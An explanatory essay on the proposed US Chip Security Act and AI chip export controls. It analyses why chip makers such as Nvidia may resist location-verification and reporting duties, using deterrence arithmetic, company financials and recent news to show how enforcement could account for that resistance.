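# Why chip makers may resist security features and reporting duties in AI compute regulation, and how enforcement can allow for it

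## What the rules ask of chip makers

Governments use AI compute regulation to try to control who can train and run advanced artificial intelligence by controlling the hardware, known as AI chips. These are processors powerful enough to train or run advanced AI models, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that the US company Nvidia sells for data centres. Since October 2022 the United States has barred sales of the most capable AI chips to China without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces this type of restriction, called an export control.

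A licence determines who may buy a chip but does much less to control where the chip goes next. The main worry is diversion, the movement of a chip to a user or country that the government never authorised. Diversion does happen. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

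Lawmakers therefore want the companies that design and sell the chips to add security features that help show where a chip is, and to report when something looks wrong. Both requirements can reduce a company's sales, so anyone who drafts such a rule has to plan for a chip maker that would rather not comply, or would rather do as little as it can. Nvidia dominates the market, and most of the evidence on how chip makers behave under export controls concerns Nvidia.

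### From the designer to the user

Many companies are involved in making, selling and running an AI chip. A chip maker, such as Nvidia or its smaller rival AMD, designs the chip, writes its firmware (the low-level software built into it) and sells it. Chip makers usually own no factory, so a foundry manufactures the chip to their design. For most advanced AI chips, that foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. Server builders such as Dell, Supermicro and Foxconn mount the chips in machines, often eight to a server. Distributors and resellers may handle the machines before they reach a data centre. The data centre may belong to a large cloud company like Microsoft or to a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. The user may be in a different country from the hardware.

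A regulator could attach duties at any of these points. Resellers and users are numerous, and a small trading company can dissolve and reappear under another name. Designers of leading AI chips are few, most have their headquarters in the United States, and they have a great deal to lose from breaking US law. Foundries are fewer still, but they make chips to other companies' designs and do not deal with the eventual buyer. Only the designer controls the firmware and the secret keys a chip can use to prove its identity, so the designer has to provide any check that runs on the chip.

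Chip designers often don't know where a chip goes after they sell it. A designer that sells to a server builder may know the next buyer but no one after that. Direct customers can also divert chips. US prosecutors allege that Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, helped divert Nvidia technology to China; Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). A duty on the designer can cover chips further down the supply chain only if later owners pass information back or the chip itself can respond to a location check.

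### Security features and reports

A chip security feature is hardware, firmware or software on a chip that helps show where the chip is or how it is used, or that limits its use. The US debate centres on location verification, which checks that a chip is in the country where it is supposed to be. A reporting duty requires a company to tell the government about sales, customers, chip locations or suspected violations.

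Security features and reporting duties are each weak without the other. A chip maker that doesn't check where its chips are may have nothing to report. Even if it runs location checks and learns that a thousand chips have stopped responding, it may tell no one unless the rules require it to.

Existing US law requires some of the reporting but almost none of the security features. An exporter of advanced AI chips must apply for a licence to ship to restricted destinations and name the end user in the application. It must also file details of its shipments, keep records for five years and give them to BIS on request. It may not make a sale if it knows that a violation will follow. The general export rules do not require it to volunteer suspicions about a customer after the sale, but BIS encourages companies to disclose their own violations and treats those that do more leniently.

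No US mandate for on-chip location verification had taken effect by early December 2026. Nvidia voluntarily went part of the way on 30 November, when it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits, according to Faisal. Nvidia set this requirement as a condition of doing business with it and can revise it. A legal duty would come from Congress, where the main proposal is the Chip Security Act.

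### How the Chip Security Act would work

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. A week later Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House bill with seven cosponsors, four of them Democrats. The fullest recent version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered in June 2026 as an addition to the annual defence bill. Much of what the amendment would require of chip makers depends on choices it leaves to the Secretary of Commerce.

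The amendment defines the covered products by their classification numbers on the US export control list, chiefly 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them, and extends to "functionally equivalent" items. It covers only products designed or marketed for data centres. It excludes gaming cards, ordinary central processors, chips that mainly route network traffic, and every chip inside the United States. The duty applies when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. Under that wording, most chips already sold and in use would not be covered until they next moved in one of these ways.

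The amendment does not state outright who has to comply. Commerce would have to require that each covered product carry or come with a "chip security mechanism", and would have to seek public comment on which categories of companies the requirement binds. Companies that fabricate chips but don't design them are exempt. The requirement would therefore most naturally fall on chip designers, though it could also cover exporters and operators.

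The timetable runs from the day the law takes effect. If the president signed it on 31 December 2026, the latest dates would be these:

- 29 July 2027 (210 days): Commerce reports to Congress on which mechanisms it plans to propose, with a study of their costs.
- 27 September 2027 (270 days): Commerce publishes proposed regulations.
- 31 December 2027 (one year): Commerce issues the final rule, and covered exports need a mechanism.
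- 31 December 2028 (two years): Commerce completes its first review of stronger mechanisms, and repeats the review yearly for three years.

After a review, Commerce could require the stronger mechanisms within two more years, so the latest date for the first set is the end of 2030.

Four kinds of mechanism would qualify. One is a periodic on-site audit or inventory, in which people count the chips at the approved data centre. Another is a periodic statement from a company that all its chips are accounted for. The amendment calls this an attestation, but chip engineers use that word for a message signed with a secret key in the chip, which proves which chip is answering and what firmware it runs. The company making the statement must be based in the United States, belong to a US-based group or have Commerce's trust. The option also depends on proof of continuous, secure control over the operation,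 repair and disposal of the chips, so it suits an American cloud company with its own data centres abroad but not a chip maker that no longer controls the chips it has sold.

The remaining named option is a ping-based check, in which a trusted server at a known location contacts the chip and uses the delay in its reply to calculate how far away it could be. Commerce could also accept any other method or combination of methods that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip, and it could vary the requirements by region and company according to risk. Of the three named mechanisms, only the ping check puts anything on the chip, so Commerce could satisfy the statute with audits and company statements without ordering chip makers to add a feature. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body to which Nvidia belongs, nonetheless called the bill's tracking mandates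 "potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The final rule "may include" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, once the company has had reasonable time to investigate or repair the fault. Companies would also have to report evidence of tampering, including attempts to fake an answer or disable the check. Requiring reports of failed checks is a good choice, because a duty to report only *known* diversion would reward companies for not finding out. The weakness is that the final rule could leave the duty out.

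Nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch, which would let somebody disable the chip remotely, or geofencing, which would stop the chip from working outside a set area. Nor does the section direct Commerce to require mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. These are rules of construction, so they establish that Congress has not ordered a kill switch, but they don't forbid one, and a neighbouring clause preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers. In practice, though, they point Commerce firmly towards checks that run in software or firmware, as does the main duty, which confines Commerce to techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment.

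Chip makers have reasonable grounds for wanting several of these limits. A remote off-switch is a target for attackers, and a customer abroad may well buy elsewhere if it thinks the US government can turn off its data centre. The amendment also requires the Commerce Department to study how each stronger mechanism would affect performance and what new vulnerabilities it might introduce.

A breach would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US export control statute, and carry the same penalties. Commerce could verify who owns exported chips and where they are, keep a register of each chip's location and user, and require the information it needs from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing them. It could waive any of the requirements only if it found that the mechanisms unduly burden US competitiveness, that they conflict with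 national security interests, and that its other export powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips free of the requirement. It would also have to give Congress thirty days' notice of the waiver and a quantitative justification.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Successive drafts of the bill extended its deadline and loosened its wording. The May 2025 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on covered chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up replacement text from July, extends the deadline to one year and replaces "outfitted with" with "be secured by". By late August, an amendment before the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) referred to a mechanism that "permits" location verification, where the earlier drafts had used "implement".

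The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version on 26 March 2026. In that version, the duty is to reliably verify whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip, rather than to verify its location as such. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims legal training, quotes the relevant clauses and compares them with the 2025 bill. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, summarizes the reporting duty in the original bill.

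| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Location verification on covered chips before export | A mechanism that reliably shows whether a chip has gone astray | Same as March |
| How far it reaches | Feasible and appropriate techniques | Those techniques, "to the maximum extent practicable" | Those techniques, so far as they match Commerce's own recommendations |
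| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Mandatory | Mandatory part of the final rule | Optional part of the final rule |
| First review of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | Two years |
| Adopting stronger mechanisms | Mandatory | At Commerce's discretion | At Commerce's discretion |

The longer deadlines have drawn the most complaints, and Rehman assumes they resulted from semiconductor industry pressure. That may be right, but the drafts show only when the wording changed, not who wanted the change. A year is also not an unreasonable time to write, test and roll out a security check across several generations of chips.

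Two less prominent changes between March and June probably matter more. The committee text required Commerce to go as far as practicable, while the June amendment requires it to go as far as its own report to Congress recommends, so a cautious report would shrink the duty before any rule existed. The June amendment also lets Commerce leave out the reporting requirement, which was compulsory in March. An administration that wanted strict rules could write them under either text, but the June wording gives a reluctant administration far more room to do less. The months after enactment therefore become as important to a chip maker as the vote.

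### Where the bill stands

The committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Committee approval does not guarantee a floor vote, so the bill's supporters turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-July, supporters were trying to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures to it, and Beijing had denounced the curbs, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

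The defense bill meant to carry the chip measures faced opposition for other reasons. The House passed its version on 22 July by only 216 votes to 212, a week after Democrats blocked the Senate's version, and the dispute in both chambers was over the war in Iran, according to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. The chip measures also needed the consent of Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. Politico reported on 3 December that Scott had signalled support for the first time, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

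Five days later Representative Mike Rogers of Alabama released the final text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which includes the chip provisions. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in the Reuters article *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, describe new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and The Business Times lists the Chip Security Act among three export control bills in the package. Negotiators softened at least one of the three, so the tracking provisions may not match Huizenga's June amendment exactly. As of 9 December the bill was not yet law, but the House could vote on it that week.

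The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and its rivals from selling chips as advanced as Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act (the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act; U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026) would push US allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

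### Circumvention and minimal compliance

A chip maker that dislikes such a rule can respond with circumvention, which means breaking a duty or making a required feature ineffective. It can also respond with minimal compliance, which is lawful and meets the wording of a duty but leaves much of its purpose unfulfilled. The examples have to be hypothetical because no location mandate is in force yet.

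Suppose Commerce requires ping checks, and a chip maker knowingly ships firmware that lets a customer move a chip out of an approved data centre and pass the check by replaying an old answer from there. The chip would have the required feature and the server would record a pass, but the check would not detect that the chip had moved. The chip maker would be circumventing the rule, and the remedy would be the penalties in the Export Control Reform Act.

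If Commerce accepts periodic audits instead, the company could comply by arranging one inventory a year on a date its customer knows months ahead. Rehman points out that "periodic" does not mean random or at short notice, and that a site with something to hide can move things around before the auditors arrive. Because the company has done what the rule required, a prosecutor would have no case, and the regulator could only respond by changing the rule to require unannounced visits.

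Whether a chip maker breaks the law depends on how the rule is drafted as much as on what the company does. For example, a chip maker might notice that fifty chips have stopped responding and tell nobody. If the final rule includes the reporting duty that the March text made compulsory, the company has broken the law once its reasonable time for checking and repair runs out. If Commerce uses its discretion under the June text to leave the duty out, the same failure to report may be legal.

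## What compliance costs a chip maker and what resistance can earn

The wording of a rule determines which kinds of resistance are legal, but whether a chip maker wants to resist depends mostly on money. Although chip makers don't publish estimates of what tracking would cost them, their accounts and the penalty statutes are public, and together these show roughly how much money is at stake.

### The costs and what offsets them

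Engineering is the most visible cost and probably the smallest. A ping-based check needs firmware, secret keys, trusted servers in enough places to time the replies, and staff to deal with chips that fail the check for innocent reasons. Nvidia already has some of this in its Fleet Intelligence software, and it has privately told a lawmaker that tracking is feasible. If a full system cost $200 million a year, it would add about half a percent to Nvidia's annual operating expenses, based on the $9.2 billion it reported for the three months to 25 October 2026.

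Delay could cost more. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the same quarter was $107.6 billion, or about $8.3 billion a week. If half of that came from exports, an unfinished security check that held up exports for a week would delay more than $4 billion of sales. Nvidia would make most of those sales later, but some customers might not wait.

A chip maker also loses sales if tracking stops smugglers, because their demand adds to its orders. It gets paid when it sells to a server builder or a neocloud, wherever the chip ends up. When the foundry can't make enough chips, the maker loses little, because the next customer in the queue buys the ones the smuggler would have bought. When chips are plentiful, it loses the whole profit on the sale. The incentive to tolerate diversion should therefore be weaker in a boom, such as the one that doubled Nvidia's revenue in the past year, than in a slump.

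Honest foreign buyers may leave too. They may worry about a remote off-switch, and a data-centre owner in the Gulf or South-East Asia may also not want the US government to know how many chips it has and where they are. Even if the maker publishes its code and invites outside inspection, it can't promise what a future US government will demand.

Knowing more also creates legal risk. A company that learns that a customer's chips have stopped responding can't safely keep supplying and repairing that customer's machines as before. Each failed check may turn a routine repeat order into a possible violation, and it leaves a record that investigators can demand.

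However, tracking has some commercial value to the maker. Data-centre operators want to know which chips are overheating, idle or missing, and will pay for software that shows this. Location records help a maker refuse warranty service on stolen or smuggled machines and defend itself if a customer turns out to be a smuggler. They may also open markets, because a government that can check where chips are has less reason to ban sales to a whole region.

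In symbols, let *E* be the cost of engineering and delay, *D* the diverted sales that tracking would cut off, *T* the sales lost to distrust, *m* the profit margin, *K* the expected cost of the extra legal exposure and *B* the maker's own benefits from tracking. Full compliance then costs the maker

*E* + *m*(*D* + *T*) + *K* − *B*.

If the total is negative, the maker would adopt tracking without a rule. If it is positive, the maker can gain by resisting, but no single form of resistance recovers every cost. Secretly weakening a location check could bring back the diverted sales, but it would do little to win back distrustful buyers, who can't see that the check is weak and will judge the chip by what the law requires it to contain. To recover those buyers, the maker has to defeat or soften the rule, or weaken the feature and let customers know, which makes discovery more likely. Legal exposure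 gives the maker a reason to collect less information, even if it doesn't want to help smugglers. A regulator who knows which cost matters most to a company can therefore guess which kind of resistance to expect.

### When breaking the rule pays

The standard way to analyse deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker treated an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of punishment and its size. If the offence brings in *Y*, the punishment costs *f* and the chance of punishment is *p*, the expected benefit is

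*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*),

where *U* measures how much the offender values each outcome. For an offender who cares only about average profit, this simplifies to *Y* − *pf*. The offence pays when the gain exceeds the probability of punishment times the penalty.

Apply this to an illegal chip sale of value *V*. The maker earns *mV*. If the law caps the fine at twice the value of the sale, the expected fine is at most *p* × 2*V*. The value of the sale cancels out, and the fine deters only if

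*p* ≥ *m*/2.

Nvidia's latest gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the products, was 74.8%. At that margin, an illegal $100 million sale would earn $74.8 million in gross profit, and the largest fine would be $200 million. The government would have to catch and fully punish at least 37.4% of such sales before the fine alone made them unprofitable. A 5% chance of that fine would be enough to deter a company with a 10% margin, so a given fine is much less effective against companies with high margins.

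Gross margin is the best simple measure of the profit on one extra sale, because the company has already paid for its research and headquarters. Nvidia's net income, after all expenses and tax, was $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, a net margin of 56.4%. Using net margin instead lowers the threshold to 28.2%.

The cap of twice the sale is the actual US rule for large transactions. The Export Control Reform Act limits the civil penalty for each violation to a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg lists the inflation-adjusted fixed sum as $374,474. Baker McKenzie (2026), another law firm, reported that it did not rise in 2026 because the White House budget office cancelled that year's adjustments. Twice the transaction is the greater amount for any sale above about $187,000, so the fixed sum rarely matters for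 a shipment of AI servers.

The threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|
| Gross margin of 74.8%, fine of twice the sale | 37.4% |
| Same, but the maker also forfeits the profit when caught | 27.2% |
| Same as the first row, but the fine comes four years later and the maker discounts future money at 10% a year | 54.8% |
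| Same as the first row, but the fine only equals the sale | 74.8% |
| Same as the first row, but chips are scarce and the smuggler merely pays 5% more than the next buyer | 2.5% |

The last row matters most for judging the present situation. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, an illegal sale earns it only the extra amount a smuggler would pay over the next customer, and even weak enforcement could outweigh that gain. The fourth row matters for judging the law because BIS can settle for less than the maximum penalty.

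A rule on security features could also deter more strongly than the basic example suggests, because the fine could cover every chip exported with a weakened check, while the maker gains only from the chips that are diverted. Suppose a maker exports $10 billion of chips with a location check it has secretly weakened, and 5% of those sales depend on diversion. At Nvidia's gross margin, the maker gains $374 million. If BIS treated every chip without a working check as a violation, the maximum fine would be $20 billion, and a 1.9% chance of the full penalty would be enough to deter the maker.

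The fine for breaking a reporting duty could be too small to deter a chip maker. Failing to report a suspicious customer isn't itself a sale, so a court might decide that the violation wasn't based on a transaction. The maximum fine would then fall to $374,474. A maker with $1 billion of future orders from that customer would have about $748 million of gross profit at stake, so one such fine would not deter it even if detection were certain. The government might be able to charge the maker for the later sales instead, or count each unreported chip as a separate violation. A rule that set its own penalty for failing to report, perhaps a sum per chip or per day, would remove the uncertainty.

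None of this arithmetic applies to minimal compliance, where the penalty is zero and any positive gain is enough to make it worthwhile.

### What the simple model leaves out

A wilful violation is a crime, and under the same statute a court can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. That is tiny compared with Nvidia's profits, but general federal law allows a fine of twice the offender's gain instead. One shipment can involve several violations, such as an unlicensed export and a false statement about the end user, so the total fine can exceed twice the value of the sale.

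BIS can also take away a company's right to export, which would hurt a company that sells worldwide far more than most fines. If an order stopped a quarter of Nvidia's sales for three months, the company would lose nearly $22 billion of gross profit at its current rate. But the threat works only if the company believes it, and Nvidia may not, because American cloud companies, AI developers and a good part of the stock market depend on it. According to *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026), President Trump called in November 2026 for the board to bring Huang back as chief executive, writing that the country needed his leadership to ensure the success of the company and of the American economy. A government that sees a company that way will probably hesitate to shut down its exports. A smaller chip maker would have more reason to take the threat seriously.

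Personal liability is harder to dismiss than a fine. An individual who wilfully breaks the export control law faces up to 20 years in prison, and shareholders can't absorb that penalty. Becker's *U* probably also differs between investors and executives. Investors with diversified holdings may judge a fine by its average cost, but an executive will usually go to great lengths to avoid even a small risk of prison. However, it is hard to prove what the executive knew, particularly in a large company where different people handle sales, firmware and compliance.

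### How much revenue is at stake

Lawful sales of AI chips to China are now a small part of Nvidia's business. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from its older Hopper generation to China, or 2.1% of its total revenue, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping those products and that its forecast included no more of them. The $2.4 billion excludes other products that Nvidia sells in China, such as gaming cards. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, by contrast, Nvidia's annual report attributed $17.1 billion, or 13% of revenue, to customers in China and Hong Kong.

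Nobody knows how much revenue comes from diversion. In the largest recent allegation, the technology news outlet The Information reported that Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, an executive at Megaspeed, helped at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips reach Chinese firms. The Business Times' *Nvidia heads for US$470 billion two-day wipeout as CEO affair fallout deepens* (2026) describes that report. The criminal investigation concerns Megaspeed, and the US government says it has no evidence of unlawful conduct by Jensen Huang, as Huamani and Madhani report. If the $7.5 billion figure is right, Nvidia's gross profit on those chips at its current margin would be about $5.6 billion, but the total sales would equal less than six days of the company's current revenue.

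These figures make it hard to argue that Nvidia's present income depends on China. Its resistance is better explained by the sales it hopes to regain there and by its sales in other countries where buyers might dislike American tracking. These other sales are much larger, but there is less evidence about how tracking would affect them, because no tracking mandate has yet applied to them.

### The Chinese summons of July 2025

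The best-known case of tracking fears affecting demand began before any tracking law existed. In 2025 Nvidia's main AI chip for China was the H20, whose performance it had reduced to fit US limits. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025, before a US licence requirement stopped shipments. In July the US government said it would allow sales again, and on 29 July Reuters reported that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 more H20s from TSMC because Chinese demand was strong.

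Two days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia. It told the company to explain the "backdoor safety risks" of the H20 and hand over relevant documents, Fortune (2025) reported. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator pointed to US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions on exported chips and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. It cited China's cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws as its authority.

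The Chip Security Act was then twelve weeks old and had not passed either chamber. The proposal alone had given Beijing a reason, or at least a pretext, to question a chip that Nvidia insisted had no back door. For a company lobbying against such a bill, Beijing's questions were harmful but also useful as an argument.

Demand for the H20 then collapsed. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work, and later that month Nvidia reportedly told suppliers to stop work on it. Kress said on Nvidia's November earnings call that H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter to October, and that the company had not received the large orders it expected because of geopolitics and growing competition in China.

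Fear of tracking does not explain the whole fall. Chinese officials also wanted companies to buy domestic chips, and the case of the H200, a more powerful chip from the same generation, suggests that this mattered more. The US government began reviewing H200 exports case by case in January 2026 and approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 chips, according to AsiaOne. The companies wanted the chips, but around 600,000 more were held up in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports as part of an effort to depend less on American technology.

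A tracking mandate could therefore cost Nvidia fewer sales in China than the summons suggests, because Beijing might block many of those sales anyway. A government with no chip industry to protect has less reason than Beijing to ban chips over suspected tracking, though it may still want guarantees that nobody in Washington can turn off its computers.

### Why chip makers have different incentives

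Nvidia has the most sales to protect and the most power to impose conditions on customers. Many developers have built their software around its chips, and switching suppliers takes time and money. Nvidia could make Fleet Intelligence a condition of business for foreign neoclouds partly because those companies can't easily switch.

AMD has less of this power. If AMD added tracking and Nvidia did not, customers with doubts about it could buy from Nvidia, the market leader. The fixed costs of a security system would also take a larger share of AMD's revenue, because a company that sells a tenth as much pays ten times as much per dollar of revenue for the same engineering. But a rule that scared buyers away from Nvidia alone would help AMD, so AMD gains from an exemption that a larger rival doesn't get.

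Google differs from Nvidia in that it uses most of its own AI chips, called TPUs, in its own data centres and rents out access to them. In May 2025 Stephen Nellis of Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations, that the company already tracked the location of these chips for security purposes. A company that keeps its chips wants to know where they are even if no rule requires it. Tracking these chips doesn't lose Google any sales to buyers who would divert them, because it doesn't sell them, and its cloud customers don't have to accept a tracking device in a machine they own. Google's example shows that tracking at scale is technically practical, but it is much weaker evidence of whether chip buyers would tolerate it. Google's position also becomes more like Nvidia's whenever it places TPUs in other companies' buildings.

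Huawei, the leading Chinese AI chip designer, gains from distrust of American chips. It has been under US trade restrictions since 2019 and would not follow a US tracking mandate. In China, and in any third country where it has chips to sell, it can market itself as a supplier that doesn't report to Washington. US controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many advanced chips it can obtain and therefore, for now, how many customers it can supply.

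These differences explain why a company may refuse to add tracking on its own but would lose fairly little if a law required it of everyone. Suppose a chip maker has $40 billion in yearly foreign sales. If it alone adds tracking and 10% of those sales move to an American rival without tracking, it loses $4 billion in sales, or about $3 billion in gross profit at Nvidia's margin. If every American maker has to add tracking, buyers who want to avoid it must turn to a Chinese chip or go without. If the maker loses only 2% of its foreign sales that way, it loses $800 million in sales and about $600 million in gross profit. The percentages are invented, but the loss should be smaller under a general rule wherever American companies are each other's main competitors.

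A maker's refusal to volunteer is therefore poor evidence of what a mandate would cost it. The reasoning also gives makers a fair argument about scope. A rule that binds Nvidia and AMD but not another supplier of similar chips would shift sales to that supplier without improving control, which is presumably why the June 2026 amendment extends to "functionally equivalent" items and allows a waiver where foreign competition is a problem. The argument is strongest when Huawei can supply the chips that buyers want.

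### Is being trusted worth more than resisting?

Many people would expect a company of Nvidia's size to comply because a scandal would cost it more than any illegal sale could earn. In the model, a scandal adds a loss of reputation, *R*, to the fine, so breaking the rule pays only if *mV* exceeds *p*(2*V* + *R*). For a company worth trillions of dollars, *R* could be enormous.

November 2026 offers a rough test. Nvidia's board opened an investigation after reports that Jensen Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang and that US intelligence agencies considered her a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the spying allegations groundless. On the morning of 9 November, Nvidia's shares fell more than 6% from the previous close of $186.64 (Rahman, *Nvidia spy drama sparks second stock market shock in a week*, 2026). The company lost about $430 billion in market value over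 two trading sessions (China Money Network, *Nvidia Rout Deepens as China Chip Allegations Put Jensen Huang Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

By comparison, the estimated gross profit on all the chips in The Information's allegation is $5.6 billion. If investors' worries about export controls caused 1.3% of the two-day fall, shareholders lost as much from those worries as the sales earned. If the worries caused a tenth of the fall, *R* would be $43 billion, and the chance of exposure needed to deter sales on that scale would drop from 37.4% to under 10%. On these numbers, deliberately helping smugglers would be a very bad bet for Nvidia's shareholders.

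The market reaction is hard to interpret, though, because investors were also worried about heavy spending on AI, the midterm elections and the loss of the company's founder. The sell-off had begun before the affair had much effect, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia faces $470 billion two-day wipeout*. The shares had their worst day on 20 November, falling 14% to $125.53 after reports that the US securities regulator was examining possible accounting issues (Ma, 2026, *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times).

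On 23 November Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, and the shares opened 33% higher, at $165.57. With about 24 billion shares outstanding, that added nearly $1 trillion to the company's market value. The government had by then told Nvidia that it saw no national security concern in Huang's return, which removed some legal risk, but Congress was still investigating the suspected diversion and the criminal inquiry into Megaspeed was still open. Investors seem to have cared more about who ran the company, and whether it had the president's support, than about whether anyone had established where the chips went.

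Nvidia responded to the pressure. On 17 November it announced a standing board committee on national security and export controls, to which its trade compliance staff will report directly, according to Tao and Chi (2026), in *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*. The Fleet Intelligence requirement followed two weeks later. Both steps suggest that Nvidia highly values being trusted in Washington, at least once Washington is paying attention, but they don't show that the company would have acted without the scandal.

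Concern for reputation also deters some kinds of resistance much more than others. Evidence that a company had sabotaged a security check would severely damage its reputation. A yearly inventory on an agreed date, or a request for a longer deadline, is unlikely to frighten investors, and some may see it as good management. Nvidia's shares reached their record high in October 2026, more than a year after the company began publicly opposing kill switches and back doors. Tracking that reassures a senator may also worry a customer in Riyadh or Shenzhen, so a company that cares a great deal about its reputation abroad can have a genuine commercial reason to keep tracking as weak as the law allows.

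## Influencing the rule before it binds

Resisting a rule carries the least risk before the rule exists. A chip maker has no duty to break yet, so its chance of punishment in Becker's model is zero, and changing a few words of the draft can lower its costs on every chip it exports for years. A maker that weakened a location check after the rule took effect would risk prosecution with each shipment. Chip makers can also lobby through a trade association, which spreads the cost among its members and makes each company's role less visible.

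Lobbying also costs little compared with what it can save. Suppose a tracking rule would cost a maker $600 million a year in lost profit, the invented figure used above for a rule that binds every American maker. A campaign that costs *L* pays for itself if

*L* < *q* × *y* × $600 million,

where *q* is how much the campaign raises the chance of a delay and *y* is the length of the delay in years. A $10.5 million campaign would only have to make a one-year delay 1.75 percentage points more likely.

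In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler explained why such campaigns often succeed. He argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The few companies a rule affects have enough at stake to study each clause and pay for campaigns, while most voters have too little at stake to learn about it. Politicians also need the votes and money that an organised industry can supply. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States set looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, and tighter ones where railways depended on short hauls, where they competed with trucks.

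Stigler thought rules that burden an industry were the exception, and the Chip Security Act appears to be such a rule. The House committee approved it 42 to 0 in the same month that the industry's main trade body opposed it. Politicians in both parties gain from being tough on China, even if voters don't follow export controls closely. Stigler's theory is probably a better guide to the details of a chip rule, which few people outside the industry read, than to whether Congress passes one.

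### Opposing the rule outright

Nvidia's best-known public attack on a chip rule came in January 2025, just after the Biden administration published its AI diffusion rule, which would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could import. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, called the rule "misguided" and a "sweeping overreach" in a blog post that also praised the first Trump administration (Fortune, 2025). In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule. Nvidia wanted this outcome, but so did several foreign governments, and the new administration had its own reasons to drop a policy it had inherited.

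The GAIN AI Act also failed later that year. It would have made chip makers offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. Nvidia objected that it never deprived American customers to serve others, and Jensen Huang lobbied against the measure in Washington in early December. Negotiators left it out of the final bill that month.

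The White House also opposed the measure, and President Trump announced within days that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, so Nvidia alone shouldn't be credited with that result. Microsoft and Amazon, however, supported the act, The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025. It would have given them earlier access to scarce chips. Their support also fits Stigler's view that each industry would try to use the state's power for itself.

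The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) has opposed the Chip Security Act since the bill's first months. In July 2025 the SIA, the technology lobby group TechNet and other industry bodies wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. They warned that the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements could "come at too great a cost and without achieving its stated goals", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In March 2026 the SIA opposed the bill again, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

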